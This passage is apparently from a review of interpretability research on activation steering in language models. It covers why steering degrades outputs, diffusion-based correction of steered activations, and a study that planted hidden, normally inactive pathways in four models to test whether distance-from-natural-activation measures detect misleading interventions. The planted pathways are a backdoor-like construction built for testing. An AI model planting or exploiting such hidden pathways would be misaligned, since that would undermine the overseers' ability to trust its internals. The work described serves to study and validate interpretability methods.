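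Later layers could also explain the sudden jumps. If they pull perturbed activations back towards attracting regions, outputs will barely change until the path crosses from one region to the next, even if every point on the path is natural. This cannot explain Sarfati and colleagues' result, because there were no later layers in that case.

Steering can also fail because the vector is poor or the model is unusually sensitive to it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering succeeds more often when the two sets of activations used to build the vector are well separated. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in which small changes to the steering vector have sharply curved effects on behaviour. Steering along these directions reversed the intended effect in 53% to 100% of cases,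 depending on the condition. This curvature describes how the model responds to steering, not how its natural activations are arranged.

### Moving activations back

A more direct test is to return a steered activation to the natural range and see whether the output improves. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained diffusion models on a billion activations from Llama models, without assuming that activations form directions, curves or clusters. To correct a steered activation, the researchers mixed it with an equal share of random noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise. The text became more fluent at the same strength of steering. This held for positive sentiment, 500 randomly chosen SAE vectors and three personality traits. Larger diffusion models helped more with sentiment.

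The correction's benefit is the best evidence that moving activations away from the natural data causes some of the damage. It also shows that later layers do not fully repair this damage, since the correction would otherwise have added little. But the correction changes the activation in many ways at once, including its length, so its benefit does not show that it worked by returning the activation to a curved surface.

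In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that stronger steering makes models' answers less coherent, and that two forms of fine-tuning show the same pattern. They too blame activations leaving a manifold, but on weaker grounds. Their formula fits the results well, but it assumes that an activation becomes less usable as it moves away from the manifold. They varied steering strength but did not measure distance from the manifold, so any other harm that grows with strength could fit the results equally well.

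### Natural-looking activations can still mislead

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether distance from the natural activations is the main danger, in which case researchers could measure it and reject interventions that go too far. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but altering an activation could switch them on. In one task, which used prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", each intervention was meant to change the next word from "he" to "she" or the reverse. Because the researchers could turn the pathways off, they knew which interventions had depended on them to succeed.

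Two standard measures of distance from natural activations could not identify these false successes. On the pronoun task, their scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On a second task, about singular and plural verbs, the scores never exceeded 0.62.

Liu and Chen had more success by looking at later layers. They recorded the range of each neuron in those layers on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, then repeated the intervention while keeping each of these neurons within its range. If the effect disappears, it depended on activity that those natural prompts don't produce. This test scored 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

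These pathways were artificial, and similar ones may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. The exception was Qwen 2.5 7B, where about 30% did when Liu and Chen searched for a subspace that changed the model's answers about verbs while excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. Evidently, a search that optimises only for the right answer can find unnatural pathways even in an unmodified model.
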